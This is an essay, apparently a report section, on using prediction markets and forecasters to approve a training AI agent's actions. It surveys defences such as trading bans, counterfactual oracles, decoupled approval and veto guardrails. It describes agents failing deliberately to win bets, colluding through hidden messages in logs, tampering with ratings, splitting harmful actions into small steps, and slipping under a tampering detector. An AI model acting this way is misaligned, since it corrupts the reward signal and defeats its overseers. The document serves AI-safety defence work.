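The best evidence that traders will act on an outcome to win a bet comes from the five-minute Bitcoin contracts on Polymarket. Dai and colleagues rejected the innocent explanation that the late trades in Bitcoin were hedges, meant to offset the risk of the bets, because the trades came in one burst at the end and many overturned bets that were nearly certain, which carried almost no risk to offset. Windows with suspicious trades were also more common at night and at weekends, when fewer people were trading and the same amount of money moved the price further.

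In their model, ordinary bettors get worse than fair odds even if they never meet a manipulator. A market used as an approver has the same problem. If honest forecasters regularly lose money to an agent that controls the result, they will leave, and the developer will lose the people who might have corrected the price.

Several AI traders might also fail to correct one another. In *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025) simulated a financial market in which reinforcement-learning programs traded on private information. Without agreeing or communicating, the programs learned to earn more than they would have under competition, and prices became less informative. This wasn't a prediction market, so the result may not carry over directly. But a developer who fills a market with trained forecasters can't assume they will compete hard enough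 to undo the effect of the agent's trades.

Suspicious trading is now common on public platforms. Reuters' *Prediction markets see surge in suspicious trades as popularity explodes* (2026) reports that Kalshi flagged more than 400 such trades between January and mid-May 2026, over twice as many as it investigated in all of 2025. A US soldier is charged with using confidential information to win $400,000 on Polymarket by betting that Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, would be removed. Kalshi also banned three candidates for Congress for what it called political insider trading.

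These cases involve people and don't show that any AI agent has bet on its own task. The increase in flagged trades may partly reflect the growth of the platforms and closer monitoring. But the cases do show how hard it is to find everyone with inside knowledge. Joseph Grundfest, a former commissioner of the US Securities and Exchange Commission, told Reuters that companies can often list the people who hold their secrets, but such lists are often very difficult or impossible to compile for prediction markets.

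### Restrictions on trading

The simplest remedy is to give the agent no account and no access to one. A developer who runs a private market can do this much more easily than Polymarket or Kalshi, because the developer decides who may trade. The market loses the agent's knowledge of its own work, but the agent can share it in a note to all the forecasters. The note may mislead them, so they should treat it like any other claim the agent makes about its work.

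Identity checks help enforce the ban. If the developer verifies every trader, the agent can't simply open ten accounts. But a check shows only who owns an account, not whether the owner is following an AI system's instructions.

Position limits, which cap how much each trader may stake, reduce both kinds of gain. Suppose each account may risk $10 in the market with b = $100. One account can raise the price from 0.50 only to about 0.55, and can earn about $32 by betting against a task priced at 0.80. But ten accounts acting together can raise the price to about 0.82, or earn about $126 on the same bet. The limit also restricts honest traders, so one person who notices that the price has been pushed up can't correct it alone.

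Huang and Shoham propose limiting how far a trader can move the price in each turn. An honest trader stops using the full allowance once the price reflects what they know, whereas a manipulator keeps moving the price. The market can therefore close when only one trader still wants to move it further. In simulations, the honest traders usually stopped first, and the price when they stopped could be much more accurate than the final price. However, a trader with unusually strong evidence would look just like a manipulator.

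To keep the agent from profiting by failing deliberately, the developer can let it bet only on success. The agent must also hold its shares until the question resolves. Otherwise it could buy shares, publish an optimistic note, sell at a higher price and then abandon the task. The developer must also block bets in other markets that could pay off if the agent fails, such as a bet on the success of a rival repair that the developer will use only if the agent's fails.

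Even if perfectly enforced, a rule against betting on its own failure leaves the agent with a reason to buy approval and falsify the record. It also prevents the agent from warning the market with a bet when it expects to fail. A complete ban on trading by the agent is safer when the market is used to approve its actions.

### How an agent can get round a ban

Banning the agent's account doesn't keep other copies of the agent out of the market. If a developer excludes the coding agent but one of the forecasters is a model with the same weights, that forecaster may be able to predict when the agent will deliberately fail, even if the two never communicate. If the developer rewards the forecaster for profit, the forecaster can collect the $155.8 that the agent can't. This is another reason to keep models with the agent's weights out of the market.

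The agent could also tell an accomplice, either a person or another AI system, that it will leave a bug in the program. The accomplice could then place the bet and share the profit. The message could be a line in a log or an odd file name. After the Hugging Face incident, a developer shouldn't assume that agents will obey rules against such messages without monitoring.

Myopic training gives the agent little reason to make such a plan for money, because the profit arrives later and goes to someone else. But a friendly trader can raise the price before the developer reads it, so if the agent messages that trader in the same step as its edit, training reinforces both the message and the edit.

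Some tips make the market price more accurate. If the agent truthfully tells a trader that its program handles every case, the price should rise. But that trader hears before the others and can profit at their expense. Publishing the agent's messages to all forecasters at the same time removes most of this advantage, though it doesn't help when only a copy of the agent would understand the message.

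The developer can also check the traders' profits for signs of collusion, as Dai and colleagues did with the Bitcoin bets, and see whether any trader wins mainly when the agent fails unexpectedly. Luck will produce some false alarms, and a careful accomplice could hide by losing a few small bets on other tasks.

Before relying on market prices, the developer can repeat the Manifold experiment on their own markets. They push a random selection of prices up or down by 5 points, keep those markets out of training, and record how much of each push remains when they would normally read the price. If three quarters of a push remains, an accomplice could raise the agent's approval by nearly 4 points for about 50 cents.

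## Designs that weaken the link between outcomes and approval

Even with good questions, careful resolvers and a ban on trading, forecasters still earn more when they predict the record accurately, and their forecasts still become the agent's reward. Six designs change this arrangement. Researchers proposed most of them for other purposes, so their value for approvers is partly inferred.

### Forecasts that only inform an overseer

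The simplest change is to give the forecasts to an overseer instead of to the training program. The overseer reads the proposed action, the forecasts and the forecasters' reasons, and sets the approval reward. The overseer may approve an action only if they can see for themselves why it helps. In the coding example, the overseer asks why easy tests have a forecast of 0.98, finds that the tests check only an empty list, and rates them low.

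This restores the limit that Farquhar and colleagues wanted, because the agent again learns only plans that a trusted human can understand. The forecasters can still point out things the overseer didn't know but can check, such as that a software library will stop working in March.

The protection fails if the overseer starts to follow the forecast. As in the panel example, giving the forecast of 0.98 a little over 15% of the weight can be enough to give the easy tests the higher rating. An overseer could easily drift that far without noticing. Writing down a rating before seeing the forecast, and changing it only for a reason they can state, helps. The developer can also show the overseer false forecasts for a few actions that are kept out of training, and measure how far the ratings move.

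The agent still gains by making an action look better than it is. An overseer who sees the agent disable an error log will object, but might accept the same edit if a note describes it as a way to save disk space. Buying shares gets the agent approval only if the price influences the overseer.

The main drawback is that the agent can't learn good plans the overseer doesn't understand. The overseer must also look at every action, so the design saves little labour.

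### Forecasters frozen before the agent acts

A developer can train a forecasting model only on events that the agent could not have affected, such as other people's finished software projects. The developer then stops the model's training and uses its forecasts as approval.

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes a detailed version of this kind of training. The system, called Scientist AI and first proposed by Bengio and others in 2025, makes predictions but has no goals of its own. It learns from a fixed dataset, and nothing that happens after people start using its predictions counts as a reward. The developers are also not allowed to choose between two versions based on how each version's predictions turned out in use.

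The dataset also separates facts from claims. A measurement counts as a fact, while a forum post is evidence only that someone wrote it. This could help when an agent is persuasive. Its note "this repair handles every case" would be recorded as the agent's claim, and the predictor would have to estimate separately whether it was true. Bengio and colleagues specify what the sorting must achieve but don't give a finished method.

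Freezing the forecaster prevents the agent from learning a hack over several rounds, because the forecaster never receives the scores of the agent's own runs. The agent also has no market to trade in.

But a frozen forecaster may already know the hack from other data. Old software projects contain many easy tests that passed, so the forecaster can still give such tests a 0.98 probability of passing, and the agent can then learn the hack in one round of training. The forecaster can also know that a disabled log shows no errors. The developer still needs to ask it about the intended outcome.

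Freezing the forecaster also rules out retraining, the usual way to correct its errors. When Choudhury's agent learned to exploit its reward model, retraining the model on fresh episodes helped. Bengio and colleagues allow later observations to be added to a larger dataset for training a new predictor. If those observations include the agent's own scores, the feedback loop returns, but more slowly. Adding only episodes in which someone has checked whether the intended outcome occurred would be safer.

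### Scoring only the forecasts that nobody reads

A forecast can make itself true when people act on it. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, propose a way to remove a forecaster's incentive to exploit this. They consider an oracle, an AI system that only answers questions. Occasionally, at random, an "erasure event" hides the oracle's answer from everyone, and an automatic system waits for the outcome and scores the answer. In all other cases, the oracle receives nothing and shuts down before anyone reads what it wrote. Its reward is

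R = I × S(F, o)

where I is 1 after an erasure and 0 otherwise, F is the outcome, o is the answer and S is a proper scoring rule. The oracle earns most by stating what it expects to happen if nobody reads its answer. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore call it a counterfactual oracle.

In one experiment, a small neural network forecast the profits of 26 fictional companies. If people read the forecast, a company's profit became 70% of what it would have been, plus 60% of the forecast. For a company that would have earned 6, the counterfactual forecast, which predicts the profit if nobody reads it, is 6. If people do read it, the profit rises to 7.8. An oracle scored on forecasts that people read would score better by forecasting 10.5, because 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 10.5 = 10.5. The network's error fell to zero for unread forecasts but not for read ones, because it had learned to make counterfactual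 forecasts.

An approver's forecasts can also be self-fulfilling. A high forecast leads the agent to practise an action, which makes success more likely. With counterfactual scoring, a forecasting model can't improve its score by inflating forecasts to produce this effect.

However, it can still foresee a hack. Suppose F is 1 if the program passes the agent's own tests. After an erasure, nobody reads the forecast, but the agent has still written the tests and the program still runs. The best forecasts are therefore

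E(F | easy tests, erasure) = 0.98

E(F | thorough tests, erasure) = 0.70

The oracle gives the same answers when there is no erasure, the developer uses them as approval, and the agent learns to write easy tests. Erasure stops the forecast from influencing the outcome, but this hack works without that influence. Similarly, a disabled error log shows no errors whether or not anyone read a forecast about it. The design also assumes that nobody can manipulate the automatic scoring.

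The developer must hide all the forecasts on a question at the same time. Armstrong and O'Rourke point out that if people ask a second oracle after the first oracle's answer is erased, the first will predict a world in which people read the second's answer. An ordinary market can't meet this condition, because traders read each other's prices. Sealed forecasts would meet it, and would also leave no public price for the agent to push up.

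Another drawback is slow learning. If 5% of forecasts are erased, the other 95% earn no score, and the developer must carry out the actions in the erased cases without reading the forecasts. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) describes a variant in which the erasures happen only in the world model that the system uses for planning. No real forecasts are lost, but they then depend on that model being accurate.

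### Rating an action that the agent did not take

*Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) addresses agents that can corrupt their own ratings. The agent draws two actions independently from the same policy, carries out one, and asks the approver to rate the other. Training adjusts the probability of only the rated action.

In an invented example, an agent is equally likely to choose an honest repair or an edit to the rating system, and the edit adds 1 to the next rating.

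| | Honest repair | Edit to the rating system |
|---|---|---|
| Rating the approver gives | 0.70 | 0.10 |
| Average rating received when the approver rates the action taken | 0.70 | 1.10 |
| Average rating received when the approver rates a separate draw | 1.20 | 0.60 |

With separate draws, the extra point benefits both actions equally, so the repair keeps its lead of 0.60. Uesato and colleagues prove that, for one common training method, corruption does not change the average update. They assume that the corruption adds the same amount whichever action the approver rates.

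They tested the method in a three-dimensional game in which an agent collects apples. The game stored the agent's feedback as the distance between two blocks that the agent could move.

| Training method | Episodes with tampering | Average true score |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| Approval of the action taken | 18% | 13.4 |
| Approval of a separate draw | 6% | 13.7 |
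| True reward, out of the agent's reach | 6% | 14.8 |

Most of the improvement came from myopic approval. Without decoupling, a similar myopic agent moved the blocks when it came across them but did not go looking for them. The remaining 6% was probably accidental, since an agent with nothing to gain from it tampered at the same rate. The averages come from only two training runs per method.

The ratings in this experiment came from a network that predicted future reward, so the approver was in effect an outcome-scored forecaster. The network had learned from the true reward, which favoured collecting apples. If it had learned from a reward that favoured a hack, decoupling would have protected that preference too. Decoupling keeps the agent from corrupting the approver's ratings, even when those ratings favour a hack, such as 0.98 for easy tests or 0.95 for a disabled log.

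Decoupling partly protects against an agent that buys shares to raise its own approval. Suppose buying shares adds 0.30 to the rating of one particular edit, and the agent buys them 5% of the time. The approver rates a separately sampled action. When that sample is the edit with the purchase, the agent has actually bought the shares only 5% of the time, so the rating rises by 0.015 on average. But the gain grows if the agent buys more often. Uesato and colleagues call such actions "self-aggrandizing" and suspect, but have not proved, that the method still works while they are rare.

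Decoupling makes approval harder because the approver has to judge an action without seeing its effects. The developer also can't score forecasts about that action without carrying it out in a saved copy of the environment. Collecting the rating before the agent acts gives much the same protection more simply, so decoupling is most useful when ratings arrive late.

### Forecasts that can only block an action

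A developer can also use forecasts only as a veto. A person supplies the approval reward, and forecasters estimate the probability that the action will cause harm. If the estimate is above a threshold, the agent can't take the action. The agent earns no reward for a high forecast of success, so forecasters can't reinforce a hack by predicting that it will score well.

*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) studies how such a guardrail should handle uncertainty. The paper describes an imaginary committee whose members hold different theories about the world, one of which is correct. Averaging the members' estimates of harm can hide a justified warning, so it is safer to use the highest estimate from any theory that is still plausible. Here is an invented example for an edit to the online shop.

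| Theory | Probability of the theory | Chance of harm under it |
|---|---|---|
| The edit is routine | 60% | 1% |
| The edit overloads the shop | 30% | 5% |
| The edit hides failed orders | 10% | 40% |

The average chance of harm is 6.1%, so a guardrail with a 10% threshold would allow the edit. The cautious guardrail ranks the theories from most to least probable and keeps each one whose probability is at least a fraction α of the combined probability of that theory and those ranked above it. With α = 0.05, it keeps all three theories and blocks the edit, because the third theory's 40% chance of harm is above the threshold. With α = 0.20, it drops the third theory and allows the edit.

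In a simulated game in which some choices could cause an explosion, a low α blocked nearly everything, and an α near 1 allowed frequent explosions. Small risks also add up. If each action has a 10% chance of harm, the chance of at least one harm over 25 actions is 93%. Even a 1% risk per action gives a 47% chance over 64 actions, a typical number of turns for the software agents in Zhang's survey.

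The Scientist AI would serve as a guardrail of this kind. In the 2026 version, it compares the odds of harm from releasing an answer with the odds of harm from withholding it. *AI Safety* (2026) proposes running the same predictor before an agent takes consequential actions, such as deploying a software patch. The comparison assumes that doing nothing is safe, which might not be true halfway through a database migration.

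A veto also depends on how people record harm. As long as the records are correct, the theories "harm occurred" and "the log recorded harm" make the same predictions, so the data can't separate them. The 2024 paper shows that a cautious guardrail will probably keep both theories until the first failure, and could therefore block a first attempt at tampering. After that, the false records count as evidence for the wrong theory. If the theories start out equally likely and each false record is nine times as likely under the second, two false records reduce the first theory's probability to about 1%, and a guardrail with α = 0.05 drops it.

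The agent still has an incentive to look harmless, because only actions that get past the veto can earn approval. Bengio and colleagues list this as an open problem, and Uesato and colleagues saw a version of it in their game. They trained a detector that missed no tampering by an agent it had not seen before. They then trained a new agent, penalizing it whenever the detector suspected tampering. The new agent learned to move the two blocks alternately, a little at a time, and in 46% of episodes it tampered while staying under the detector's cut-off.

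An agent could also split a harmful action into steps that each look safe. For example, it might rename the error log, change a setting the next day and restart the server a week later. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge in the 2026 paper that acceptable steps can add up to harm, and they suggest a risk budget for the whole run.

The same paper argues that training is unlikely to produce a predictor that helps cause a complex harm. For example, a chatbot might cause the harm only if the guardrail makes 100 errors with each of 100 users. If 1% of predictors made each error independently, the share that made all 10,000 errors would be 10^−20,000. The paper gives this figure only as an illustration, and it applies to faults that arise by accident, whereas an agent can search for faults. If the guardrail wrongly allows one harmful edit in 100, an agent that tries 500 independent variations has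 a 99% chance of finding one that the guardrail allows.

The developer can weaken this incentive by dropping blocked actions from the training data instead of penalising them. Harmful actions that are not blocked may still earn approval and become more common, so a second detector that plays no part in training is useful as a final check. If a market supplies the harm estimate, the agent must not trade in it. With b = $100, pushing a correct estimate from 8% to 4%, below a 5% threshold, would cost the agent only about $1.63 on average.

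### Markets that resolve without an outcome

Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023), in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*, propose paying forecasters according to a later forecast instead of an outcome. People forecast one after another, and the market closes with some probability after each forecast. The last forecast, r, becomes the reference. An earlier forecaster who said p receives a payment based on

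r ln p + (1 − r) ln(1 − p)

which is highest when p equals r. If the reference is 0.80, a forecast of 0.80 scores −0.50 and a forecast of 0.50 scores −0.69. The last few people receive a flat fee. The reference forecaster has therefore learned several things that no paid forecaster could see. Nobody knows in advance who will be last, so nobody can exploit that position.

Earlier forecasters do best by reporting honestly if the reference forecaster honestly combines all their forecasts with further information. Each one's best prediction of the reference forecast is then their own honest estimate.

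This design lets the developer ask the approver directly about the intended outcome, even if nobody could ever resolve the question. Honest forecasters would give the program that follows easy tests a 0.30 chance of being correct. The agent also has no record to falsify, but it can still mislead the forecasters with a false explanation, and there will be no result to correct them.

The argument for honesty relies on forecasters sharing a common prior, which Brown and McCormick consider necessary. Suppose one group of programmers thinks a program has a 70% chance of being correct, and another group looking at the same program thinks 30%. If the reference forecaster is equally likely to come from either group and reports honestly, everyone else does best by reporting 50%, even though neither group believes it. Brown and McCormick's argument is informal. They think the mechanism might remain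 fairly truthful if the priors are similar, but nobody has shown how similar they must be.

The paper also lists assumptions that would fail if forecasts were used to approve an agent's actions. It assumes that forecasters don't care about the outcome, but an agent with a trading account has a stake in getting approval. Forecasts also mustn't affect the outcome, and an approver's forecasts do because they train the agent. Finally, each person should take part only once, so the developer has to verify identities to prevent one trader from making all of the last few trades.

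*Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024), a review, calls the word "market" misleading here because the method mostly compares people's reports with one another. It finds little reason to trust an ordinary market that pays out at its own final price, since traders could push the price up merely because they expect others to do the same. In one project, researchers settled markets on scientific replications this way because the replications were taking too long. But the traders had expected real results, so their accuracy is weak evidence that markets would be accurate if traders knew no results were coming.

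Brown and McCormick mention a more promising version, in which the developer places trusted people at the end and uses their judgement as the reference. The other forecasters then predict what this informed panel will decide, including its likely mistakes.

### Comparing and combining the designs

| Design | Pass-through | Influence on resolution | Gains from trading | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
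| Forecasts inform an overseer | Blocks hacks that the overseer sees through or can't justify | Blocks tampering that the overseer notices | Small unless the price sways the overseer | Loses good plans that the overseer can't follow |
| Frozen forecaster | Stops learning over several rounds, but not hacks it already knows | Still rewards tampering it expects to work | None, since there is no market | Forecasts become outdated |
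| Counterfactual oracle | No protection | No protection | Sealed forecasts leave no price to push | Few forecasts earn a score |
| Decoupled approval | No protection | Protects the rating, but not the resolution | Weakens purchases of approval while they are rare | The approver rates actions without seeing their effects |
| Veto only | Predicted success earns nothing, but looking harmless helps | May miss harm that the record hides | The agent could buy a low estimate of harm | Blocks useful actions |
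| Self-resolving market | Low if forecasters honestly judge the intended outcome | No record to falsify, but the agent can mislead forecasters | Still needs a trading ban | Relies on a common prior, with no check against results |

For low-stakes training, such as a coding agent in an isolated environment, a frozen forecaster is a good starting point. Before the agent acts, the developer uses the forecaster to predict whether a later panel will judge the code correct. Between rounds, the developer can retrain it on work that the panel has checked. An overseer reviews a sample of actions, concentrating on odd-looking ones with high forecasts. If the forecaster is capable enough to steer the agent's training, counterfactual scoring is worth adding, because a bad action taken after an erasure wastes only computing time.

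An agent that sends messages, spends money or changes live systems needs a stricter combination of safeguards. Only an overseer who understands an action should be able to reward it, and a separate frozen forecaster should be able to block it. The overseer shouldn't be able to lift a block just because the agent gives a convincing explanation. The developer should limit the total risk of a run, keep the agent out of any market and store the records where the agent can't change them. The developer should also confine erasures and other random choices to a test copy. If ratings can't arrive before the agent acts, decoupled approval reduces the benefit of tampering with them.
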